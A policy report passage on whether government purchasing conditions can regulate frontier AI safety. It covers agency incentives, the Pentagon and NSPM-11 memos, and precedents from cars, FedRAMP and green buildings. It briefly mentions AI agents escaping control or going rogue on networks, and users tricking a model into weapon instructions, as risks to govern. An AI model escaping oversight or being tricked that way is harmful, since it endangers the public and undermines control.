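Suppose the delay for testing costs the agency $20 million, and the tests cut the probability of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point. The tests then save an expected $100 million overall. An agency that would suffer 1% of the harm saves only $1 million of that, so it skips the tests. It would run them if its share were above 20%.

Most officials also care about people outside their agency and worry about blame, and the Pentagon would certainly treat a biological attack on an American city as its concern. But the harm from a delay is certain and their colleagues complain about it within weeks, whereas nobody notices the accident that a test prevented. Officials are also unlikely to take the blame for an attack that somebody planned with a consumer chatbot.

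### Why a purchasing office makes a weak regulator

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, developed the fullest version of this objection. His article *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises the British government for giving public buyers thin guidance on AI and leaving them to turn broad principles into contract terms. He calls this approach "regulation by contract" and considers it a "regulatory hallucination", a plausible but wrong answer that its supporters give with confidence. Orla Lynskey's review of the article in the online law journal Jotwell identifies two assumptions that he rejects.

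One idea is that a purchasing office can control both the vendor and the department that will use the system. Sanchez-Graells calls this "two-sided gatekeeping" in *Regulating public and private interactions in public sector digitalisation through procurement*. The office would have to be able to refuse the department, but its job as the department's agent is to get what the department asks for. An office inside the department answers to the same managers as the users, while a department can often buy without a central office or at least keep control of some of the terms.

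Once the contract is signed, the purchasing office loses most of its influence, because the department using the system decides whether the vendor is meeting the terms. Suppose the vendor must test every update before supplying it, and the department urgently needs a new feature. If they skip the test, the department gets its feature sooner and the vendor saves money, and the purchasing office may never hear about it. Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges*, gives the similar example of a department that accepts a less accurate system to meet its performance targets.

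The other assumption is that the buyer makes the rules and the vendor follows them. Sanchez-Graells, in *Procurement tools for AI regulation by contract*, goes through the buying process to show how the vendor gains the upper hand:

- Officials can ask vendors in advance what is feasible, but vendors guard their secrets and can steer the requirements towards what they already do.
- A demanding minimum may attract no acceptable offers and force officials to start again, so they have a reason to set a low one.
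- Officials who cannot define "trustworthy" for themselves refer to technical standards, which industry may have written.
- At the award, officials can only collect promises about future conduct, so they risk choosing "the best liar".
- A broken promise may give the buyer no more than a claim for money, and a department that depends on the system cannot quickly end the contract.

His remedy is a law that sets minimum requirements for vendors regardless of their contract terms, and an independent authority to enforce those requirements. The authority would certify systems, authorise their use and monitor them afterwards.

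Sanchez-Graells writes about British and European agencies that use AI on their own citizens, for example in welfare decisions. His argument is in one way stronger for frontier safety, because an agency that buys a chatbot may never hear from the victims of an accident in the developer's laboratory, whereas a welfare department hears from the claimants it has wronged. The argument is weaker where a fault would harm the agency itself. A department might waive an accuracy target to save time, but it is much less likely to waive a test for leaks of its own secrets.

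### The Pentagon's strategy memo

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend.

Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. This purchasing condition requires less caution from the vendor, and Anthropic refused it.

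Other parts of the memo could matter as much for safety. Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". A vendor that wanted 60 days to test a military version would therefore be at a disadvantage against one that needed ten. He also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. Officials must report how fast they deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. The memo orders no comparable measure of accidents or unsafe behaviour.

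If the Pentagon adopted a safety test as policy, the board could waive it at its next meeting, but it could not waive a test that Congress required. The 30-day target is easier to reconcile with testing because the 30 days start at public release, so a government tester could examine the model beforehand without delaying the Pentagon.

### The June memorandum on national security AI

On June 5 President Trump gave similar instructions to the intelligence agencies and everyone else who runs national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay" and to buy from several vendors.

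NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to end contracts and subcontracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the exception to two of the President's advisers within 30 days.

A safety advocate would support some of those policies. Agencies must make sure that their AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test them rigorously. A developer might therefore lose its contracts if its models repeatedly ignored instructions, but it might also lose them if it repeatedly withheld new models from agencies while it finished its own tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the policies into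 contract requirements. The wording of those requirements will largely determine which kind of developer is more likely to lose its contracts.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system their missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppose a developer learns that users can trick its model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and wants to install a stricter filter the same day. The government has good reason to review the filter first, because a poorly designed one could block a military unit's work during an operation. But the government's copy of the model keeps the flaw until the government approves the change.

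### When the best model came from a restricted supplier

The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk when the company gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. White House officials were soon negotiating to use the model in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA was among the early users, and a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said others in the Defense Department were using it too.

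Other agencies still wanted Mythos in June, although the White House had given them no guidance on using it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 amid the dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

The Pentagon restricted Anthropic for imposing too many limits, so these events do not directly show what would happen to a safety condition. But they suggest that a restriction is hard to keep in place when staff badly want the product. If an agency had barred Mythos for failing a safety test, the agency's cyber specialists would have had the same reasons to ask for an exception.

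Even so, the Pentagon carried out most of its own ban. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. He added that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model. Michael had an interest in saying this, because he had written the memo justifying the designation.

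The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so it could drop a model that failed a safety test. That would have been much harder when it depended on Claude.

The users would still have to accept the substitute. One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, and complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, did not let staff build agents. NSPM-11 orders agencies to close this gap between what the public and their own staff can use, but an extra month of testing would widen it.

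### Where the buyer has its own reasons for caution

For decades, military buyers have imposed strict safety standards when their own people were at risk. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented proof that the parts and workmanship keeping water out of a submarine meet its standards. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a SUBSAFE requirement alone, because a separate technical authority decides which designs are acceptable.

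AI can also hurt the agency that buys it. A model that fabricates intelligence or leaks secrets could get people killed, and a foreign spy who tampered with it could do even more harm. NSPM-11 therefore gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to draft standard test methods and a joint strategy that includes basic security practices for national security AI. They had the same deadline to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft. The government might help vet a developer's staff or secure its data centres, which would protect the public as well as the agencies.

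Precautions against misuse by outsiders would hardly affect an agency's own use of a model. If a developer adds a filter that stops members of the public from getting help building a bomb, a clerk using the government's version to draft letters will not notice. The agency has no reason to oppose the filter, but little reason to use its bargaining power to demand one.

| Risk | Who bears most of the harm | What caution costs the agency | Does the agency want what the public wants? |
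|---|---|---|---|
| A spy tampers with the government's model | The agency | Time for security checks | Yes |
| A thief steals the model's weights | The agency and the public | Little | Yes |
| An AI agent goes out of control on the agency's network | The agency first | Some speed and convenience | Mostly |
| Someone plans an attack with a consumer chatbot | The public | Almost nothing | Yes, but it gains little by insisting |
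| An AI agent escapes during a test at the developer | Other organisations | Possibly a later next model | Only partly |
| A developer releases a model before finishing its tests | The public | A longer wait | Often not |
| The agency's own staff use a model dangerously | People outside the agency | Refusals that hinder its work | Often not |

Loss of control appears twice in the table because the agency's interest depends on where it happens. The Pentagon would want to know at once about an agent that ignored orders on a military network. If the same model broke into a third party's computers while its developer was testing it, the Pentagon might still worry about its own copy, but it would not have to repair the damage.

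The last row includes uses that the agency's leaders have approved. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but an agency's own purchasing office is very unlikely to stop the agency from doing something lawful but harmful. GSA's draft ban on refusals, which treated a vendor's caution as an obstacle to the government's work, would have raised the same problem.

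### Separating the buyer from the tester

One remedy is to have another body run the tests. GSA has an interest in offering models that agencies like on USAi, but under the March 2026 agreement, CAISI supports the platform's evaluations. CAISI doesn't need the models for its own mission, so a delay harms it much less than it harms the users. CAISI's support also gives ordinary buying teams expertise they lack, which answers part of Sanchez-Graells's argument.

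But CAISI can only advise. Tillipman describes the agreement as supporting GSA's evaluation needs, so GSA and the agencies still decide whether to offer or buy a model. CAISI also depends on developers to volunteer access to their models, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. Tillipman adds that CAISI lacks resources and statutory backing. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments, which removed its best means of embarrassing an agency that ignored a bad result.

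Under such a split, a tester in the Commerce Department can at least disagree with the Pentagon about a developer. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said "we trust Anthropic". The next day, Michael insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The exchange also suggests that the Pentagon would feel free to ignore the tester.

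The NSA combines roles that CAISI and GSA divide. Its director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered" and, under NSPM-11, also helps write the test methods for national security AI. The agency has reportedly been a keen user of Mythos too. It has the expertise for this work, and it has reportedly rejected some frontier models in private, which suggests that it can be strict.

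The agency's interests still differ from the public's. A developer whose model is covered can offer the government up to 30 days of early access, so an agency that wants a first look at new hacking tools has a reason to designate more models as covered than safety requires. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the public is usually safer when the software's maker fixes it, but an agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep the flaw secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether either motive has influenced a decision.

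Moving the public standard to CAISI, as Tillipman proposes, would take it away from an agency with these motives. But a single office with early access to every frontier model would attract thieves and companies seeking influence, which is one reason Tillipman also wants outside assessors.

SUBSAFE is evidence that a department can keep these roles separate internally for decades. The Navy had a strong reason to do so, because a failure would kill its own crews. When a failure would harm strangers instead, a department's leaders have less reason to back a tester who says no.

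### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has faced a similar conflict over nuclear power. Under a 1954 law, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, while making the country's nuclear weapons. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff into a separate branch, but the same commissioners still ran both sides. Critics continued to accuse it of putting the industry's growth first. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts questioned whether its safety rules were adequate.

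Congress ended the arrangement with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC and gave its licensing and safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Another new agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over the research and the weapons.

The AEC's main conflict was between promoting an industry and regulating it, whereas an agency buying AI wants a product for its own use. The comparison is still useful because both kinds of agency have a reason to dislike delay. Congress went much further than the agreement between CAISI and GSA. The new commission it created could refuse a licence to a company that sold nothing to the government, and the President could not merge it back into the promoting agency by memorandum.

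Congress gave the regulator's commissioners fixed terms and allowed the President to remove them only for specified causes, but in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

The 1974 Act also left most of the government's own nuclear weapons plants outside the new commission's licensing. The agency that ran them continued to oversee their safety. In 1988, after serious safety and contamination problems, Congress created an outside board to review the plants, but it can only make recommendations. A law separating AI buyers from AI testers could leave the same gap if it exempted national security systems, as OMB's rules on buying AI already do.

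## What happened when purchasing conditions were used on other industries?

For decades, federal and local governments have required their suppliers to meet safety and social conditions, in industries including carmaking and cloud computing. Four facts about each case help readers judge whether frontier AI would follow the same path: the government's share of the market, whether one product line could serve all buyers, whether compliance was easy to check, and whether a general law followed.

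### Safety equipment in government cars

In 1956 Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, began holding hearings on car safety. The industry generally held that drivers caused accidents and that the answer was to educate them. The House passed Roberts's bill on government cars in 1959 and again in 1962, but the Senate did not agree until 1964. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles without the "reasonable passenger safety devices" that the General Services Administration (GSA) required. GSA could already have set such standards under the Procurement Act of 1949, but it had asked only for equipment that carmakers already offered.

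GSA published its standards for 17 items on June 30, 1965, including padded dashboards, dual brakes, seat belt anchorages and impact-absorbing steering columns. Congress had given carmakers a year and 90 days from publication to comply, so the requirement took effect on September 28, 1966, almost 25 months after the law passed. By then it was nearly redundant, because President Johnson had signed a safety law for all new cars 19 days earlier.

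Carmakers had already begun to change the cars they sold to the public. General Motors announced that it would make six optional safety features, including rear seat belts and padded dashboards, standard on all its 1966 cars, according to Time's *Autos*. Time reported that GM then added collapsible steering columns and dual brakes to all its 1967 models, and that American Motors planned to buy the columns from GM. According to Time, almost all new American models had both features by the autumn of 1966, along with four-way flashers and extra padding, all four of which were on GSA's list.

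People at the time disagreed about whether GSA deserved the credit. Howard Pyle, president of the National Safety Council, a private safety group, told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that the standards for government cars were prompting changes in all cars. The chairman, Senator Abraham Ribicoff, replied that carmakers had acted because Congress had called them in to testify. Ribicoff was probably closer to right, since the government bought too few cars to force a redesign, and Time also attributed the announcements to pressure from Congress. Carmakers could at least learn from GSA's list which features officials considered reasonable.

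The list was not very demanding. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader complained that GSA had let company engineers comment on the final draft until it went to the printers. He thought the list mostly endorsed safety devices that carmakers already sold as options.

About 49,000 people died on American roads in 1965. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-563* (1966) required the Secretary of Commerce to set safety standards for motor vehicles, whoever bought them. The first standards were due by January 31, 1967, less than five months after Johnson signed the law. Nader's book helped bring the law about, and so did General Motors' use of private detectives to investigate him, for which the company had to apologise at a televised hearing.

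Officials could work that fast because GSA had already written most of the standards. *Safer-Car Legislation In U.S.*, a newspaper report from June 1966, had predicted that the interim rules would probably be those for government cars, which the four big American carmakers already met. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) found that GSA's standards were a source for 16 of the 22 original passenger-car standards. Carmakers supported nearly all of the 22 and had already built most of them into their cars.

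This head start had a drawback. The new steering-column standard was a rewrite of GSA's, and every General Motors car already met it. The standard allowed a force of up to 2,500 pounds on the driver's chest in an impact at 15 miles per hour. In 1970 regulators proposed a limit of 1,200 pounds at 20 miles per hour, but dropped the proposal after the industry objected. A standard that most sellers already meet is quick to adopt, but regulators may struggle to tighten it later.

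Once the general law was in force, GSA stopped leading on car standards. In *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970), the National Transportation Safety Board examined how the two agencies divided the work and urged GSA to "again" develop higher standards for government cars than for other cars. A version of the purchasing duty remains in force as *Title 40, §17102* of the U.S. Code, though it is no longer important.

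GSA also had trouble finding sellers. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg, 1968) reported that GSA asked for bids on 3,177 sedans in early 1968 and received only one, from American Motors. Price is a likelier explanation than the undeclared boycott by Ford, General Motors and Chrysler that Ribicoff suspected. The law let GSA pay no more than $1,500 for a sedan, and similar cars wholesaled for more than $1,900. Still, three of the country's largest companies could ignore a federal order worth about $4.5 million in a market where Americans bought more than nine million new cars a year.

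### Accessible technology

Congress added Section 508 to the Rehabilitation Act in 1986 and made it enforceable in 1998. Since 2001, the software, websites and equipment that federal agencies buy have had to meet published accessibility standards. For example, a program must work with software that reads the screen aloud for blind employees.

Vendors had to document how far each product met the standards. Tillipman describes how public bodies and large companies beyond Washington also began to ask for this document, since it saved them from writing their own standards. Vendors also found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. They could sell the accessible version to everybody, since customers who didn't need its accessibility features lost nothing by having them.

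Tillipman does not measure how much more accessible commercial software became, and a vendor's document does not guarantee that its product works. The government's own record is poor. In its first government-wide assessment, published in 2023, GSA found that less than 30% of the government's most viewed web pages, documents and other technology fully met the accessibility standards, although agencies had been required to meet them for more than two decades.

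Congress has never extended Section 508's standards to private companies in general. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers many businesses that serve the public, but it contains no technical standard for their websites, so companies and disabled customers still argue in court about what it requires.

### Cloud security

OMB created FedRAMP by memorandum in December 2011. Before then, each agency had to check a cloud service's security itself, even if another agency had just done so. Under FedRAMP, an accredited outside assessor tests the service against a common list of security controls, an agency authorises it, and other agencies can reuse the authorisation.

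FedRAMP operated under guidance for eleven years before Congress wrote it into statute in December 2022. The statute told agencies to presume that an existing authorisation was adequate for their own use. But as passed, the provisions expire after five years, in December 2027.

While FedRAMP was guidance, agencies did not always follow it. The Government Accountability Office surveyed 24 agencies in 2019, and 15 said they sometimes used cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP. But vendors took FedRAMP seriously, because one authorisation could let them sell to the whole federal government. Over the two years before the survey, the number of authorisations at those agencies rose from 390 to 926.

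FedRAMP became a market standard in a narrower sense than Section 508 did. Several large cloud companies built separate regions for government customers, with their own data centres and limits on which staff had access. Private customers of the ordinary service do not automatically get those protections. Some state governments have adopted a scheme modelled on FedRAMP, but Congress has not passed a general law requiring cloud companies to meet FedRAMP's controls for all customers.

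Schoemaker (2024) argues in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* that federal cybersecurity rules had a wider influence. The government was a major customer of many top companies, and its cybersecurity framework became the "de facto standard" for governments and industries worldwide. Schoemaker adds that companies often apply federal requirements to their commercial business too. This is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of people in the industry rather than a comparison with companies that had no federal sales.

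### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, asked whether private developers built greener after their city adopted a green standard for its own buildings. The standard was nearly always LEED, a certificate from the nonprofit US Green Building Council, which awards points for features such as energy efficiency. A developer registers a project at the start and earns the certificate once the building is finished.

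The data covered 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with a green policy were larger, richer and more environmentally minded than the rest, so private developers there might have built greener buildings even without one. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared cities of similar size with similar rates of Toyota Prius ownership, using the hybrid car's popularity as a measure of environmental concern. They left out the four largest cities, which had no good match, and cities that also imposed green rules on private builders. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without.

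Each year under a policy added about 2.1 private registrations to a city's total, roughly 30% of the average total of 7.4 over the whole period. Cities that bordered an adopter but had no policy themselves also gained, by about 12% of their average. A city council can't speed up permits for green projects in the next town, so faster permitting by the adopter can't explain its neighbours' gain.

The data best fit an explanation based on expertise. Developers hesitated to plan green buildings because few architects and contractors knew the standard, and architects and contractors hesitated to learn it because few developers wanted it. A city that needed green libraries and fire stations gave architects and contractors a reason to learn the standard. Cities with a policy gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than similar cities without one, although this estimate was only weakly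 significant. Simcoe and Toffel also found that more professionals nearby led to more private registrations, and that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

The 30% estimate is less certain than it looks. When Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities before and after adoption, the increase among adopters was no longer statistically significant, although the increase among their neighbours was. The matching also cannot rule out unmeasured differences between cities that adopted policies and those that didn't. The study also counts registrations rather than energy saved.

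Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying the result where the government buys little, sellers gain few direct benefits, or the standard is already mature. By one estimate they cite, governments at all levels accounted for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction. Certified buildings also earned rents 3% to 5% higher than similar uncertified buildings, so developers had a reason to seek certification even without the city's example.

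California introduced a statewide green building policy in August 2009, which is one reason the study's data end in 2008. The study did not test whether the cities' purchasing rules helped bring about the state policy. The cities and the state may instead have responded to the same voters.

### Affirmative action by federal contractors

A company might also keep following a purchasing condition after its contract ends. The economist Conrad Miller tested this in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), using the hiring rules for federal contractors.

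President Johnson's 1965 order required contractors to take active steps to recruit and promote minority workers. Contractors above a certain size had to write a plan, compare their workforce with the people available to hire, and set goals where they fell short. The order set a company-level condition, since it also covered employees who never worked on a government contract.

Miller used annual reports from 1978 to 2004 in which larger American employers counted their workers by race and occupation. Workplaces came under the duty at different times, as their companies won contracts, and many later left it, so Miller could track how a workplace's staff changed after the duty began and after it ended. Five years after a workplace first came under the duty, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. At a workplace with 1,000 employees, that is eight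 more Black employees than it would otherwise have had.

The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace left federal contracting. Miller argues that this happened because the duty led employers to improve how they screened applicants. A company that had relied on personal referrals might start using tests or structured interviews to find good candidates it had been missing. Having already paid for the better method, it would have no reason to drop it when it stopped contracting.

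The effect is modest, and a rise at contractors does not mean an equal rise across the economy, because some of those workers would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Firms that become contractors also change in other ways, such as by growing, and the analysis has to separate those changes from the effect of the duty. Former contractors also remained subject to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers in general from discriminating by race. Miller's result is still the best evidence that the effect of a purchasing condition can outlast the contract that imposed it.

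A frontier developer that built a good system for testing models because of an agency's contract might likewise keep using it after the contract ended. Most of the cost would come at the start, and the system would catch faults that its private customers also dislike. If the contract instead required the developer to delay releases, it would leave no such system behind, and the developer would gain by dropping the delay as soon as the contract ended.

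President Trump revoked the 1965 order in January 2025 and gave contractors 90 days to wind down their compliance. The order had lasted decades longer than the vaccine and minimum-wage orders, under presidents of both parties, but a president could still revoke it without Congress. Congress had created similar contractor duties towards disabled workers in 1973 and veterans in 1974. Trump could not revoke those duties by order because they were in statutes.

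The end of the order will be an imperfect test of Miller's finding. The duty lapsed for earlier contractors because their contracts ended, and nobody objected if they kept their methods. Since 2025 the government has also threatened contractors with fraud suits over unlawful diversity programmes, which gives them a reason to abandon even practices they would otherwise have kept. A later president can therefore release developers from a safety condition and also use the same contracts to penalise practices that an earlier administration required.

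### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Government's share of the market | One product line for all buyers? | Easy to check? | Did a general law follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Very small | Yes | Yes, by inspecting or crashing a car | Yes, within about two years |
| Accessible technology | Small for most products, but a large single customer | Usually | Partly; vendors document their own products | Only in part |
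| Cloud security | Small beside private demand | Often not | Yes, with trained assessors | No; Congress codified the purchasing scheme |
| Green buildings | Large | No, but the same architects and suppliers | Yes, through a certificate | Yes, in California |
| Contractors' hiring | Contractors employ about a fifth of US workers | The duty covers the whole company | Workforce numbers yes, effort no | A ban on discrimination, but no general duty of affirmative action |
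| Frontier AI | Very small for the largest developers | The model yes, its safeguards not always | Some tests yes, conduct inside the company no | Not at federal level by early December 2026 |

In the federal government's share of the market, frontier AI looks most like the car industry, because the largest developers, like the big carmakers, could do without federal orders. GSA's car standards spread anyway, but carmakers had already developed most of the equipment and faced pressure from Congress. A test that every leading developer already runs might spread in the same way. The car standards are a weak precedent for an expensive new requirement, because GSA never asked carmakers for one.

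Whether the government and the public get the same product depends on what the agency asks for. Training a separate frontier model for the government would be very expensive, so a change to the model itself would probably reach the public, as the steering column did. A developer can add filters or data centres for one customer, so conditions on those are more likely to lead to a separate government version, as FedRAMP did.

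Frontier AI's biggest disadvantage compared with these other industries is that safety is harder to check. An inspector can see whether a car has a padded dashboard, but if a model fails to help a tester make a biological weapon, the model may be safe or the tester may not have tried hard enough. Defence cybersecurity, where a framework also became a contract requirement, shows the risk of taking a seller's word. Vendors at first certified their own compliance, and Schoemaker cites a 2019 audit of nine contractors which found that they lacked many of the required controls, including some of the most basic.

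Experience with green building suggests how agencies could make frontier models easier to check over time. Few outside organisations can test these models for weapons risks, partly because few customers pay for such tests. If agencies required these tests, more specialists would enter the field, and a bank or a regulator could later hire them. The government's small share of the AI market matters less here than in a developer's decision to comply, because even a few federal contracts could provide a large share of a young testing firm's income.

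The government would also be choosing the test that everyone learns. Simcoe and Toffel warn that purchasing rules can lock a market into the standard officials pick, and that this is most dangerous when companies wrote the standard to head off stricter regulation. GSA's car standards came close to being written that way. An AI standard based on what developers already do could take effect quickly but then prove as hard to tighten as the limit on steering columns.

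### Do conditions lead to laws or replace them?

The car case is the best evidence that purchasing conditions prepare the way for legislation. Regulators took most of their first standards from GSA, so they could meet a deadline of less than five months. But the political will to regulate came from rising deaths, Nader's book and the scandal over the detectives, not from GSA's standards. Purchasing conditions on AI could likewise give Congress tested definitions and methods for a future law without making the law any more likely to pass.

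When Ribicoff's subcommittee asked Pyle about federal rules on car design, he used a purchasing condition as an argument against them. He said he saw no need for more legislation, given the 1964 law on government cars. Congress passed the general law seven months later. Pyle's argument failed at a time when tens of thousands of people were dying on the roads every year. Frontier AI has caused break-ins and lawsuits but nothing on that scale, so an AI company that made the same argument today might have more success.

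Affirmative action comes closest to being a case where a purchasing condition replaced a law. Presidents began using defence contracts against racial discrimination in 1941, and Congress banned discrimination by employers generally in 1964. But the stronger duty, to take active steps, stayed in contracts for almost sixty years. Congress never extended it to all employers, probably because there were never enough votes. If so, the purchasing condition did not prevent a law, and until a president withdrew it, it achieved something that no law Congress would have passed could have.

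With FedRAMP and Section 508, Congress legislated about federal purchasing and mostly left private sales alone. This may be the most likely outcome for AI if purchasing conditions work smoothly, because few people in Congress would then see an urgent need to address models that agencies don't buy.

These cases do not show that purchasing conditions usually lead to general laws or that they usually prevent them. General laws followed in some cases, but a path from the purchasing standard to the law is documented only for cars. No purchasing condition clearly blocked a law, but one could have done so undetected, because a law that Congress never seriously considers leaves little evidence of what stopped it.

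The choice of cases also makes purchasing conditions look better than they are. People remember FedRAMP and Section 508 because they lasted, and researchers can study only conditions that ran long enough to produce data. The vaccine and minimum-wage orders led to neither a market standard nor a general law. A fair test would list every condition that governments imposed in some period, including the ones they soon dropped, and compare the affected industries with similar ones that had no condition. The five cases alone can show that a purchasing condition need not prevent a general law, but not how often one follows.

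## How do state purchasing rules work beside state frontier AI laws?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that regulates frontier developers directly, while their agencies buy AI under separate rules. California has done the most on both routes. Its purchasing order covers illegal content, bias and civil rights, and its frontier law covers catastrophes, so a developer could comply with one without meeting any of the other's requirements.

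### California's purchasing order

On March 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom gave California's Departments of General Services and Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) would have vendors "attest to and explain" their safeguards against harmful bias, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance. The list is open-ended, so the departments could add safeguards against helping users develop biological weapons, but the order doesn't mention weapons or loss of control.

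Newsom's order sets no penalty for a vendor that cannot certify. Agencies "may" build the certifications into their contracting where existing purchasing law allows it, and a vendor could lose a sale by failing to sign only if they do. The law firm Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that agencies don't have to re-examine existing contracts. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest". An attestation is also weak evidence, since the vendor describes its own policies and nobody has to test them.

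The departments had until July 28 to send their recommendations to the governor, and the order does not require anyone to publish them. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cites the March order in its list of the state's AI measures but mentions no finished certification.

The March order also covers vendors themselves. It required officials to recommend reforms that would bar state contracts with companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The state's chief information security officer must also review any new federal finding that a company is a supply chain risk. If the officer considers the finding improper, the two departments must make sure agencies can easily keep buying from the company. The news site PYMNTS connects this clause to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, although the designation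 came almost four weeks before the order. The designation restricts federal contracts, so California hardly needed the clause to keep buying Claude, but the clause may reassure nervous state buyers.

### Grading the use instead of the model

California already had working rules for buying generative AI. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026) announced statewide contracts that have let state and local bodies buy low-risk office tools since June 29. A department under the governor must assess the risk before it buys. Under the technology department's procedure, it keeps the assessment form on file for a low-risk use and goes ahead. For a moderate-risk use, it sends the form to the technology department and waits for a review. For a high-risk use, it must also consult the technology department. The state encourages local governments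 to assess risk but does not require it.

The risk grade depends on how the buyer will use the tool. A model that could plan a cyberattack would therefore count as low-risk if a department wanted it to draft letters.

Other states have similar priorities. A 2023 Connecticut law, for example, requires agencies to check that an AI system will not cause unlawful discrimination before they use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026) recommends reviewing riskier purchases more closely, as San José and Colorado do, and requiring a fact sheet from every vendor. It analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of their provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. A state that wanted contract terms on weapons risks would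 have almost no existing terms to build on.

### The three frontier laws

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

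A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for these risks, protects unreleased model weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Unlike most purchasing conditions, these duties cover what happens inside the company.

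| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers above closely matching thresholds |
| Main duties | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal risks, whistleblower protection | Much the same without whistleblower protection, plus a filing with the state | Much the same as California, plus an audit |
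| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside review | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used any | Optional, with the same disclosure | Compulsory every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
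| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |

In all three states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

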